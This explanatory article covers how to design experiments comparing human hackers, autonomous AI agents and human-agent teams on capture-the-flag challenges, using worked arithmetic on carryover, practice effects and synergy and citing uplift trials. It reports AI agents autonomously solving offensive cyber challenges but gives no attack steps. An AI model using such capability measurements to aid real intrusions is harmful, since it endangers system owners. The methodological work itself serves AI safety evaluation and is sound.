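# Within-subject and between-subject assignment in experiments comparing human hackers, AI agents and human-agent teams

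## The three conditions and the two ways of assigning operators

Experiments that compare human hackers, AI agents and human-agent teams measure how often each breaks into a computer system under controlled conditions. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software tools. It runs commands, reads the output and chooses the next command without a person typing each step. The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The organisers hide a secret token (the flag) inside a deliberately vulnerable machine or program, and an attempt succeeds if the attacker recovers it. Trials that measure what AI access adds to human performance are called human uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running these studies, report in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that they increasingly inform decisions about the release and regulation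 of AI models.

The designer of such an experiment must decide which conditions to include and whether the same person can take part in more than one. Using each person twice saves money, since people with hacking skills are hard to recruit. It also affects how the results should be interpreted, because someone who has attacked one system brings new knowledge to the next.

### An example with 40 operators

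Suppose a laboratory recruits 40 operators, the people who will do the hacking, and gives them access to a test network with no route to outside machines. The network has two targets, chosen to be about equally hard: a web application that fails to check what a logged-in user is allowed to see, and a server with a badly configured service. The laboratory also has one AI agent. Every attempt has the same time limit and ends in success or failure.

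The experiment has three conditions:

- human-alone: an operator attacks a target without the agent;
- agent-alone: the agent attacks a target without a human;
- team: an operator directs the agent or works alongside it.

"Alone" needs its own definition. Paskov and colleagues found that some uplift studies limit the comparison group to internet search or other non-AI tools, while others give it access to human experts or alternative software. In the example, the operator working alone keeps ordinary security tools and a search engine and loses only the AI.

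Let the success rates be 30% for the human alone, 40% for the agent alone and 50% for the team. These are invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic. Two quantities follow from them:

augmentation = team − human alone = 50 − 30 = 20 points

synergy = team − the higher of human alone and agent alone = 50 − 40 = 10 points

Augmentation and synergy are both differences in the share of targets compromised, measured in percentage points. Augmentation is what someone who already employs human hackers would gain by giving them the agent. Synergy matters to someone who could also run the agent without the humans.

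### Why synergy needs all three conditions

The definitions come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many earlier experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues counted a combination as synergistic only if it outperformed, on average, both the human alone and the AI alone.

Synergy is therefore the smaller of two differences, team minus human (20 points here) and team minus agent (10 points). An experiment that leaves out one of the solo conditions can calculate only one of these differences, which gives an upper limit on synergy but no lower limit. If the human succeeds 30% of the time and the team 50%, augmentation is 20 points whatever the agent can do alone. Synergy, however, is 10 points if the agent alone succeeds 40% of the time, zero if it succeeds 50%, and −15 points if it succeeds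 65%. In the last case, adding human operators lowers the agent's success rate, but an experiment without the agent-only condition would still report a 20-point gain.

Augmentation and synergy also diverge in real data. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used one interface and one level of AI accuracy for several classification tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so augmentation was 14 points and synergy was −4. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%, so both measures were 9 points. The hotel reviews look like the better use of the AI when the tasks are ranked by augmentation, but they rank lower on synergy, and the negative value means that people should have left that task to the AI.

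Across the whole collection (370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023), human-AI combinations did better on average than humans alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (synergy, g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples, so these figures do not translate directly into a difference in targets compromised. Synergy varied with which partner was better alone, averaging 0.46 when it was the human and −0.54 when it was the AI.

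Those experiments mostly predate current generative AI, and the average is now mainly of historical interest. The same team has since published a successor restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents largely carried it out, searching for and screening studies and extracting their data. It pools 1,955 effects from 420 papers and finds much the same pattern, with augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35. But the synergy figure uses only 171 of those effects, from 54 experiments, because the other experiments didn't measure the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those 54 experiments may differ systematically from the others, and that their audits of the automated pipeline were small.

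Neither average is a good forecast for a hacking experiment. Over 90% of the effects in the 2024 synthesis came from tasks in which people chose among options or gave a number. Breaking into a server is closer to open-ended work, for which the synthesis had only 34 effects and an average synergy of 0.19, not distinguishable from zero. The warning about the missing condition still applies to hacking experiments.

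Hacking studies have tended to leave out one of the three conditions. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools and half did not, so the trial measured augmentation. On the easiest series of challenges, the gain was 18 points for novices and 5 for technically experienced participants, though the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. A RAND team later gave the same challenges to an AI agent with minimal human oversight. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, including those that participants had almost never completed with AI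 help.

Comparing the two RAND results does not measure synergy, because the participants used chatbots from 2025 and the later test used an agent running on models from 2026. Subtracting one result from the other would give a large negative number, but it would mix the effect of adding a human with the effect of a newer AI. Measuring synergy requires the same agent, with the same tools and time limit, to work both alone and in the team.

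Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a different pair of conditions, humans with AI and AI alone. They gave 41 participants an AI assistant during a live 24-hour competition with 17 newly written challenges, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best of 12 agent configurations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Augmentation can't be estimated because there was no randomised group without AI. The agent's score still sets a ceiling on synergy, because any AI-assisted team that scored below the agent had negative synergy relative to it, however well the team's members would have done unaided. It is less clear how much can be concluded from this, because the agent was the best of 12 configurations and was not the assistant the participants had used.

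Tang and colleagues also found that challenges hard for people were not always hard for agents, and vice versa. The definition of synergy doesn't account for these differences. Suppose the laboratory's matching failed, so that operators alone succeed on 45% of attempts at the web application and 15% at the server, while the agent succeeds on 20% and 60%. The averages are still 30% and 40%, and a team at 50% still shows 10 points of synergy. But sending operators to the application and the agent to the server would achieve 52.5% without any teamwork. Reporting success rates for each target alongside the average would show this.

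### Between-subject and within-subject assignment

Under between-subject assignment, each of the laboratory's 40 operators serves in only one condition. Twenty attack a target alone and 20 attack one with the agent, with half of each group assigned to each target. At the assumed rates, about 6 of the 20 working alone succeed, compared with about 10 of the 20 working with the agent. The RAND trial used this kind of assignment, and most uplift studies broadly do the same. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a language model.

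Under within-subject assignment, each operator works in both the human-alone and the team condition, attacking one target alone and the other with the agent. The same 40 people now produce 40 solo attempts, with about 12 successes, and 40 team attempts, with about 20. Strong operators tend to do better than weak ones in both conditions, so comparing each operator's two results also removes much of the variation due to skill. In medicine, *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* reports that this design theoretically needs half the sample for the same precision, and even less once the smaller variation within individuals is taken into account.

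If all 40 operators worked alone first, any improvement from one attempt to the next would count in the agent's favour. A crossover design deals with this by randomly assigning operators to different orders. In the two-order version, 20 operators work alone and then with the agent, and the other 20 do the reverse, so each condition comes first equally often.

The choice of assignment may affect published results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, augmentation averaged 0.74 in experiments that measured the same people in both conditions and 0.52 in those with separate groups. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference for synergy was not. The experiments were not randomly assigned to their designs, and they also differ in tasks and participants, so the difference in augmentation could come from learning between attempts or from something unrelated.

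### Practice, carryover and differences between the groups

Three things besides the agent can make the four sets of results in a crossover differ. The first is the practice effect, p, which is the change in a second attempt that occurs whichever condition came first. Operators get used to the test network and the scoring, or they get tired, in which case p is negative. Medical statisticians use the broader term "period effect", which *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* describes as a systematic difference in outcomes between treatment periods.

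Carryover is the further change in a second attempt that depends on what the first condition was. It takes the symbol cS after a solo attempt and cT after a team attempt. An operator who has just watched the agent at work may, for instance, copy its methods when working alone. With the assumed success rates, the expected results in percent are:

| Order | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
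| Solo, then team (20 operators) | Human alone: 30 | Team: 50 + p + cS |
| Team, then solo (20 operators) | Team: 50 | Human alone: 30 + p + cT |

If p = 5, cS = 0 and cT = 10, the second-attempt results are 55% for the team and 45% for the human alone. But p = 0, cS = 5 and cT = 15 would produce the same figures, so the experiment cannot separate improvement due to practice from carryover common to both orders. In both cases, cT exceeds cS by 10 points. This difference is differential carryover, and balancing the order does not remove it from the comparison of solo and team results.

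The groups given each order can also differ by chance, because random assignment makes them equal only in expectation. If the 20 operators who start alone happen to be better hackers, their results will be higher in both attempts, whereas carryover can alter only the second. With 20 people, a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a chance difference between the groups can easily be mistaken for carryover or hide it.

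Carryover is often easier to handle in drug trials because only one of the treatments is likely to cause it. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials* illustrates carryover with an active drug and a placebo, where only patients who take the drug first are likely to carry an effect into the second period. The statistical model in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* likewise has a carryover term for the active treatment and none for the control. A hacking experiment has to allow for carryover in both directions, because operators also learn from the hours they spend probing a system in a solo attempt.

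### What an agent can forget and an operator cannot

Trialists usually handle carryover with a washout, a gap between treatments in which the effects of the first can fade. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* advises crossover designs only where a treatment's effect disappears fairly soon after the patient stops taking it. Operators may forget some details of a target over a few weeks, but no gap of practical length will return them to the state of someone who has never seen it, so the example has two targets instead of one.

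Unlike a person, an AI agent can repeat a task with no memory of an earlier attempt. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so what it retains from an attempt is in the session record and any notes or files that the software saves. The laboratory can delete these and start a new session as often as its budget allows. It also has to restore the target between attempts and keep the model version constant. Sperisen and colleagues observed one AI model using the progress that a different model had made on a system, which saved it time and money. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that what was nominally the same model refused many more requests after an update.

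With those precautions, every attempt behind the 40% for the agent alone can be a fresh start, on both targets. The 30% and the 50% come from conditions that involve people, and in the two-order crossover, half of the attempts behind each of these two figures are a person's second attempt.

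## What operators carry from one attempt to the next

Operators in the crossover begin their second attempt after spending hours on the test network. By then, some have broken into a machine, and half have watched the agent work. The table lists seven things they may carry over, the first condition that produces each one, and its likely effect.

| What the operator carries | First condition that produces it | Likely effect on the second attempt | Survives a change of target? |
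|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of layout and credentials | Either | Raises success | No, unless the targets share accounts or design |
| A known route to compromise | Either, more often team | Raises success sharply | Only if the new target has a similar weakness |
| General technique and tool skill | Either | Raises success | Yes |
| Techniques copied from the agent | Team | Raises solo success | Yes |
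| Knowledge of the agent's habits | Team | Raises success in a later team attempt | Yes |
| Fatigue | Either | Lowers success | Yes |
| Reliance on the agent | Team | Lowers solo success | Yes |

The signs are expectations, and there is little evidence for some of them. Where either condition can produce an effect, only the part that differs between the two orders is carryover, and the rest is practice. For example, if operators learn a full route into the server more often in a team attempt than in a solo one, that difference is carryover.

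### Knowledge of the target

Suppose the laboratory had only one target and used it for both attempts. On the second attempt, operators would already know the server's services and accounts, and any passwords they had recovered. That would save time, but a complete route to compromise would save far more, because an operator can often repeat it in minutes. At the example's success rates, 50% of the operators who worked with the agent first would bring a working route to their solo attempt, compared with only 30% of those who started alone and then joined the agent.

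Operators may not understand a route that the agent found for them. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, participants who ran a command suggested by the AI assistant took a median of 23 seconds to report the result, and they very rarely rejected a suggestion after reviewing it. The challenge author, who reviewed a sample of the logs, thought these participants were acting as little more than an interface between the AI and the system. Someone who learned nothing this way could still repeat an attack from saved commands.

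The same competition shows how the effect of target knowledge can be confused with the effect of teamwork. After the best autonomous agent had scored 4,900 points, Tang and colleagues asked its developers to return to the five challenges it had failed, this time with a human guiding the agent. The pair solved two of them, which raised the score to 5,700 and moved the agent from second place to first. In one case, a person with relevant experience seems to have helped by stopping the agent from repeatedly trying to run a program that its environment couldn't display. But the agent never got a second attempt at the failed challenges alone, so some of the 800 extra points may have come from the retry rather than the human's guidance.

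Restoring the machine to its original state between attempts removes files, accounts and tools left from the first. Changing passwords, addresses and machine names also makes an operator's notes less useful. Neither measure does much to stop an operator from reusing a route they remember. Someone who knows that a web application fails to check permissions on a certain page can find that page again after every password has changed. The laboratory needs a second target with a different weakness, and it then has to match the two targets for difficulty.

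The laboratory should also withhold solutions, including published ones, until each operator has finished both attempts. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, describe a competition in which teams used language models. The competition banned public write-ups and required full logs, and judges gave no credit for a challenge if the log showed the correct flag without the steps leading to it. The same check would work on second attempts, where missing steps may mean that the operator already knew the answer.

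Operators can also learn a route from each other. Halfway through the crossover, 20 people have attacked the web application and will attack the server next, while the other 20 have done the opposite. If the two groups talk over lunch, each could learn a route into its next target.

A biology trial shows how much separation between groups is practical. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without large language models (LLMs) for eight weeks. They put the two groups in separate rooms, blocked email and messaging, let participants read discussion forums but not post, and prohibited study outside the sessions. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the group without LLMs said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI tools for help. A crossover that takes one or two days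 gives operators far less time outside the sessions to share what they have learned.

### General technique and tool skill

Operators also learn things that apply to any target on the network, such as how the test environment behaves, which tools work well on it and how to divide up their time. They keep this knowledge when they move to a new target. They gain it whichever condition comes first, so most of it is a practice effect.

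People can improve a lot from one attempt to the next. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in three phases. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases, and two of the three groups could buy hints from a simulated AI in the middle one. The 75 people who never asked for a hint went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute to 3.86, a rise of 90%. The study took a median of 56 minutes. The group with no AI access improved by about three times the largest difference in improvement between groups.

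The puzzles favoured rapid learning because they were unfamiliar and contained recurring cues, and because participants saw the correct solution at the end of each one. An experienced operator using familiar tools has less to gain from practice, though a novice on a new test network may resemble the puzzle solvers more closely.

A solo attempt may teach an operator more than a team attempt does. If so, part of the improvement on a later attempt is carryover. Wu and colleagues estimated that people who spent a larger share of the middle phase working independently gained more ability. After accounting for initial ability and independent effort, they found no clear relationship between the number of hints people bought and how much ability they gained. Participants chose how to spend their time, so the link between independent work and ability gains is only an association.

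Operators could use what they learn alone to direct the agent. Tang and colleagues found that participants with more security knowledge gave the assistant better material, including hypotheses about the challenge and relevant error messages. These participants differed in expertise before the competition began, so the comparison can't show how much a few hours of solo work would add. The finding is still a reason to expect cS, the carryover from a solo attempt into a team attempt, to be positive.

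The simplest countermeasure is to have operators warm up on a practice target before the first attempt that counts. The warm-up should last until they are past the early period when they improve fastest, and the practice target shouldn't share a weakness with either real target.

### Techniques copied from the agent

An operator who watches the agent work may learn about a new tool or a more systematic order for checking a system, and can use what they learned when they next work alone. In a two-attempt crossover, this carryover occurs only when the team attempt comes first. It should raise solo success, including on a new target.

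The most direct account of what operators carry from one hacking attempt to the next covers a single person. For *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed an undergraduate with no competition experience through almost a year of capture-the-flag challenges with an AI agent. With its help she solved four of five challenges from a national competition. She reported gaining practical skills in finding weaknesses and using tools, and said she could now do beginner tasks on her own.

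That last claim is the one that matters for carryover, and Schachner and Wachter didn't test it. The participant was also one of the two authors, and she had about six years of experience in IT operations and engineering, so she may have learned faster than most novices. She was compared with 29 volunteers who reported their own results in a survey, and for some challenges only four of them gave a time. The study didn't compare her with an equally inexperienced person learning without AI. It makes copying plausible for a motivated learner over several months, but it doesn't show how much an operator learns in one afternoon.

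Tang and colleagues describe a similar case over a shorter period. One participant, who reported no experience in any of the competition's subjects, kept asking the assistant for explanations, used the answers in later tasks and solved several challenges. Others with similar experience repeatedly asked it for the whole answer. If operators differ this much, an average carryover near zero could hide a benefit for some of them.

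Even if experimenters take away scripts, notes and chat logs after the team attempt, operators will still remember what they learned. Experimenters can give all operators time with the agent before randomly assigning them to work alone first or with the agent first. Operators then have a chance to copy the agent's more obvious techniques before either attempt, so the two groups start with more similar knowledge.

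The 30% solo success rate would then describe operators who had already learned from the agent, so the experiment would measure the benefit of having the agent available but not the benefit of having watched it before. That is probably the more realistic comparison for operators who use agents at work, but it isn't safe to assume that all operators do. Of the 29 people in Schachner and Wachter's survey, 10% used AI agents autonomously and 31% said they had no experience integrating AI into their work.

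### Knowledge of the agent's habits

Working with an agent also teaches operators how much context to give it, which kinds of task to hand over, and when to interrupt. In the two-attempt crossover, each operator makes only one team attempt, so this experience has no later team attempt to affect. In longer designs, such as team, solo, team, it can carry over from the first team attempt to the second.

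Inexperience is still a problem in the shorter design. If everyone uses the agent for the first time during the team attempt, the 50% success rate applies only to beginners. Experienced users could do much better. Tang and colleagues recorded 2,299 messages between 38 participants and the AI assistant, and divided the conversations into separate tasks. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with little experience. Some of that gap probably reflects security knowledge or choice of task.

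The messages also show how people's use of the assistant changed during the 24 hours. Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with it by trial and error, but the most common pattern was handing over whole tasks. Tang and colleagues say in summary that teams delegated larger pieces of work over time. Their more detailed analysis found this among lower-scoring teams and people with less AI experience, while higher-scoring teams gave the assistant whole challenges early on and later broke the work into smaller parts.

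It is hard to know how much of either change was due to learning. Teams chose the order of their challenges, and Tang and colleagues suggest that stronger teams may have used the AI to collect easy points before putting more of their own effort into difficult ones. Participants were also tired by the end. An experiment with several team attempts would need to randomise the order of the targets to separate these explanations. It should also report the amount of delegation by skill level, since opposite trends could cancel out in an overall average.

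Trust changes with experience too. Participants in the competition expected less from AI afterwards than before. In the biology trial, people with access to LLMs became less convinced between weeks 2 and 8 that the models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Operators may therefore check the agent's work more carefully in a second team attempt, even if the agent is no less reliable.

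Training with the agent before randomisation reduces this problem in both orders. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants, including those who would later work without LLMs, four hours of training. It covered prompting, image and document tools, and handling false answers. The exercises used general scenarios rather than examples from the study's tasks, so they didn't give away solutions.

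Four hours may not have been enough, since Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may require more prompting skill than participants gained from the training and the trial. They recommend stronger and more frequent training. More exposure alone might not help, because people who used the models heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. In a hacking experiment, it would be better to train operators until they can direct the agent successfully on a practice target than to train them for a fixed number of hours.

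### Reliance on the agent

An operator may also come to depend on the agent, which is the opposite of copying it. After handing most of an attack to the agent, an operator may make less effort when next working alone, give up sooner, or have learned less than they would have from a solo attempt. This effect occurs only after a team attempt and persists when the target changes. Several recent experiments have looked for it outside hacking.

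*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants before exclusions. Some participants practised with an AI assistant and others without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems alone.

| Test | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone after unaided practice | Difference |
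|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −17 points |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −13 points |

The first result is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues removed people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the practice began, and the difference fell to 6 points. People in the AI group also skipped more of the final problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could easily be due to chance.

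In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may have arisen because less motivated people asked for more answers.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI help in high school mathematics, points in the same direction. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 students in Turkey and four 90-minute sessions. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practised unaided, but scored 17% worse on the later test. Students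 with a version that gave hints without revealing answers solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the unaided students.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers, whose work is closer to hacking, to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI group scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and did not finish the original task significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

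Other results are more favourable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and the people who benefited had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts. The paper also describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much participants learned.

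In the last phase of Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, all groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been able to buy cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had access to AI. In a hacking attempt with a strict time limit, slower work could mean fewer successes. Performance with AI was also a poor predictor of later solo performance and tended to overestimate it for people who had bought hints.

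These results don't apply directly to a crossover, because most of the experiments compare people who practised with AI to people who practised without it, and a crossover has no group that works alone twice. After a team attempt, operators could do worse alone than they would have after a solo attempt, but still better than on a first attempt. This happened in the puzzle experiment, where the group with cheap hints improved between its two solo phases, but by less than the group with no AI. So evidence that AI reduces learning doesn't establish that a second solo attempt will fall below 30%.

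The effects may be smaller in hacking. Most of these experiments taught people something new or gave them short exercises, while a skilled operator has built up technique over years, and one afternoon with an agent is unlikely to erase it. Shen and Tamkin's developers are the closest match, but they took a test on material they had just learned, whereas an operator has to break into a different system. Loss of persistence seems more likely to transfer, since hacking involves long periods without progress. It could affect novices and people who delegate entire attacks more than experts who use the agent for small tasks.

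A laboratory planning an experiment should treat the sign of cT, the carryover from a team attempt into a solo one, as unknown. Operators who copy techniques from the agent raise cT, while operators who come to rely on the agent lower it. A small cT could therefore be the sum of two large effects that cancel out, and the balance may change with a different agent or more experienced operators.

Some simple precautions would reduce reliance. The laboratory can tell operators from the start that they will have to work alone on one target, and pay them for each target they compromise. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, payment didn't depend on the number of correct answers, and participants could skip problems without penalty. Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers and found no loss of accuracy, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the payment. Recording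 how long operators work and when they give up would show whether a low solo success rate came with reduced effort.

### Fatigue and the limits of washout

Several hours of hacking will tire most people, so the second attempt suffers whichever condition came first. If both conditions are equally tiring, fatigue is a negative part of p. It becomes carryover if one condition tires the operator more than the other, whether that is working solo or supervising an agent.

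There is little evidence on whether working with or without AI is more tiring. Participants in the biology trial reported similar levels of effort and frustration with and without LLMs, but Schachner and Wachter's participant said the agent made the early stages less overwhelming. Neither study compared how tired people were before a second task.

Washout works for fatigue because people can recover without forgetting anything. A meal and a rest will help, and sleeping between attempts should remove most of the difference in tiredness. The laboratory can also limit the length of each attempt and ask operators to rate their tiredness before the second one begins.

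Operators who found an exploit in an earlier attempt can skip most of the search the next time if they recall just the kind of weakness or roughly where it was. Seeing the login page again may be enough to remind them.

Radiology studies can use a washout period to counter memory because individual scans are hard to remember after a few weeks of ordinary work. In a common design, each radiologist reads the same set of scans twice, once with AI and once without, several weeks apart (often about four). The radiologist may see hundreds of scans in a session, spends a short time on each and usually doesn't learn which answers were right. An operator, by contrast, may spend hours on one server and knows for certain when the attack has worked, because the flag appears.

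Tang and colleagues similarly used a gap to check their own analysis. The researcher who had classified the participants' messages waited 21 days, then reclassified 50 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the earlier labels. Washout is reasonable here because there were thousands of labels and no flag to confirm any of them. But giving an operator the same server after 21 days would mostly test whether they remembered how to get in.

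During a long gap, operators may practise, talk to each other or use other AI agents at work, and some won't come back. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. A longer gap might still reduce reliance on the agent, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they couldn't tell how long the effect lasts. For most hacking experiments, an overnight break and a different target are probably better than several weeks between attempts on the same machine.

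## How carryover distorts the estimate of team synergy

Any carryover that remains after a break and a change of target alters operators' success rates on the second attempt. The laboratory then averages these with the first-attempt rates. A two-order crossover produces only four success rates, so a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate how far carryover shifts each average.

### The four success rates and the two formulas

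Let H, A and T be the true success rates of the human alone, the agent alone and the team, meaning the rates for operators making their first attempt. In the example these are 30%, 40% and 50%. Suppose that practice raises the success rate on any second attempt by 4 percentage points (p = 4). Suppose also that a solo attempt adds another 6 points to a team attempt that follows it (cS = 6), and that a team attempt adds another 16 points to a solo attempt that follows it (cT = 16). These hypothetical figures describe operators who learn something by working alone and more by watching the agent.

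| Order | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Solo, then team | H = 30 | T + p + cS = 50 + 4 + 6 = 60 |
| Team, then solo | T = 50 | H + p + cT = 30 + 4 + 16 = 50 |

With 20 operators in each order, the crossover estimate for a condition is the average of its first-attempt and second-attempt rates:

human alone = H + (p + cT)/2 = 30 + 10 = 40

team = T + (p + cS)/2 = 50 + 5 = 55

Subtracting one from the other gives the estimated augmentation:

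estimated augmentation = (T − H) + (cS − cT)/2 = 20 − 5 = 15

Practice cancels because it adds p/2 to both averages. Carryover cancels only if cS and cT are equal.

The comparison with the agent works differently. The agent starts every attempt fresh, so its 40% contains no practice that could cancel the practice in the team's 55%:

estimated team − agent = (T − A) + (p + cS)/2 = 10 + 5 = 15

The same crossover therefore understates augmentation by 5 points and overstates synergy by 5 points. A company relying on these estimates would undervalue the agent by a quarter when deciding whether to give it to its hackers, and would overvalue hackers by half when deciding whether to add them to an agent it already runs.

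Penn State's *15.5*, a university statistics lesson, gives the general rule that differences between the periods of a crossover don't distort the comparison of treatments if every treatment occurs equally often in each period. The human-alone and team conditions satisfy that rule, but the agent has no second period in the relevant sense, even if the laboratory runs it many times.

The team-minus-agent formula does not include cT, the carryover from a team attempt, so the synergy estimate is unaffected by cT, whose sign is very uncertain. If operators came to rely on the agent and cT were −10 instead of 16, the human-alone estimate would fall to 27% and the estimated augmentation would rise to 28 points, but estimated synergy would still be 15 points.

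The team leads by 20 points on first attempts (50 against 30) and by 10 on second attempts (60 against 50). The crossover estimate, 15 points, is the average of these two leads. Ho and Min (2025) prove in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that the usual regression estimate is always a weighted average of the differences at each attempt. Random assignment is enough to make the first-attempt comparison valid, but the second-attempt comparison requires further assumptions, including equal carryover in both directions.

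Whether practice effects cancel out also depends on how the laboratory averages the results. Suppose 25 operators complete the solo-first order and 15 the team-first order, with p = 4 and no carryover. Pooling all the attempts in each condition gives an augmentation of 21 points instead of 20, because more of the team attempts are second attempts. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) recommends calculating the difference within each order, then averaging the two. Here the differences are 24 and 16, which average to 20.

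No averaging method corrects for operators who leave because of what happened in their first attempt. Ho and Min describe a cancer trial in which the sickest untreated patients die before the second period, so the patients who remain are healthier than the original group. In a hacking experiment, operators who fail alone might be less likely to come back. Those who return for the team attempt would then be better hackers on average, and the team's success rate would rise even without carryover.

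### Using one order for everyone

A laboratory might prefer a single order because it is easier to schedule. The choice of order makes a large difference to the synergy estimate, even with the same operators and the same carryover. The agent alone succeeds 40% of the time in every row of the table.

| Design | Human alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
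| Crossover with both orders | 40 | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Everyone solo first | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Everyone team first | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When everyone works alone first, the human baseline is correct, but all the practice and solo carryover raise the team's score, so both estimates are 10 points too high.

When everyone works with the agent first, the team's measured rate of 50% is correct, and so is its 10-point lead over the agent. But carryover raises the solo rate from 30% to 50%, so the estimated augmentation is zero instead of 20 points. Estimated synergy is also zero instead of 10 points, because the team is compared with whichever does better alone, and that now appears to be the operators rather than the agent.

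The team-first result could lead a laboratory to conclude that the agent is useless to its operators, when they work better alone because of what they learned from it. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials* points out that a placebo taken after an active drug can similarly appear effective.

### Which partner looks better alone

Carryover into solo attempts can also change which partner counts as the better one in the synergy calculation. The crossover adds (p + cT)/2 to the human-alone rate, which is 10 points in the example. An agent that truly outperforms the operators by less than 10 points will therefore appear weaker than them.

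The next table keeps the operators and their carryover the same and varies the agent.

| Agent alone | Better alone in truth | Better alone in the crossover | True synergy | Estimated synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Human | Human | 20 | 15 |
| 35 | Agent | Human | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | Agent | Tie | 10 | 15 |
| 52 | Agent | Agent | −2 | 3 |

With the weakest agent, synergy equals augmentation in both columns, so the crossover understates synergy by 5 points. With the strongest agent, the crossover overstates synergy by 5 points. This turns a small loss into a small gain, which would lead the laboratory to recommend adding people to an agent that does better without them.

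For the agent that succeeds 35% of the time, the estimated synergy is correct only because two errors cancel. The crossover raises the team's success rate by 5 points, but it also raises the baseline by 5 points, from the agent's 35% to the operators' inflated 40%. Anyone using these results to assign solo work would choose operators over the agent, but operators who had never worked with the agent would have a success rate 5 points below the agent's.

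The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues grouped experiments by whether the human or the AI performed better alone. A meta-analysis that does this would misclassify an experiment in which the agent scores 35% alone and carryover has distorted the human baseline.

### Attempting the same target twice

Carryover is largest when operators attack the same target in both conditions. This example assumes that anyone who breaks in the first time can do it again, and that everyone else has the usual chance of success on the second attempt: 50% with the agent or 30% alone.

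Of the 20 operators who start alone, 6 succeed. All 6 succeed again with the agent, and 7 of the other 14 succeed for the first time, for a total of 13. Of the 20 who start with the agent, 10 succeed. All 10 succeed again alone, and 3 of the other 10 succeed for the first time, also for a total of 13. The success rate on the second attempt is 65% in both orders.

Under these assumptions, a second attempt counts as a success if the operator has broken in on either attempt. By then everyone has had one attempt alone and one with the agent, so the second attempts have the same success rate in both conditions. Averaging them with the first attempts halves the estimated augmentation, whatever the first-attempt success rates are. In the example, the average success rate is 47.5% for the human alone and 57.5% for the team, so the estimated augmentation is 10 points instead of 20.

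Estimated synergy is also 10, which happens to be correct here. If the agent's solo rate were 45%, true synergy would be 5, but the estimate would still be 10 because the team would still be compared with the inflated human baseline.

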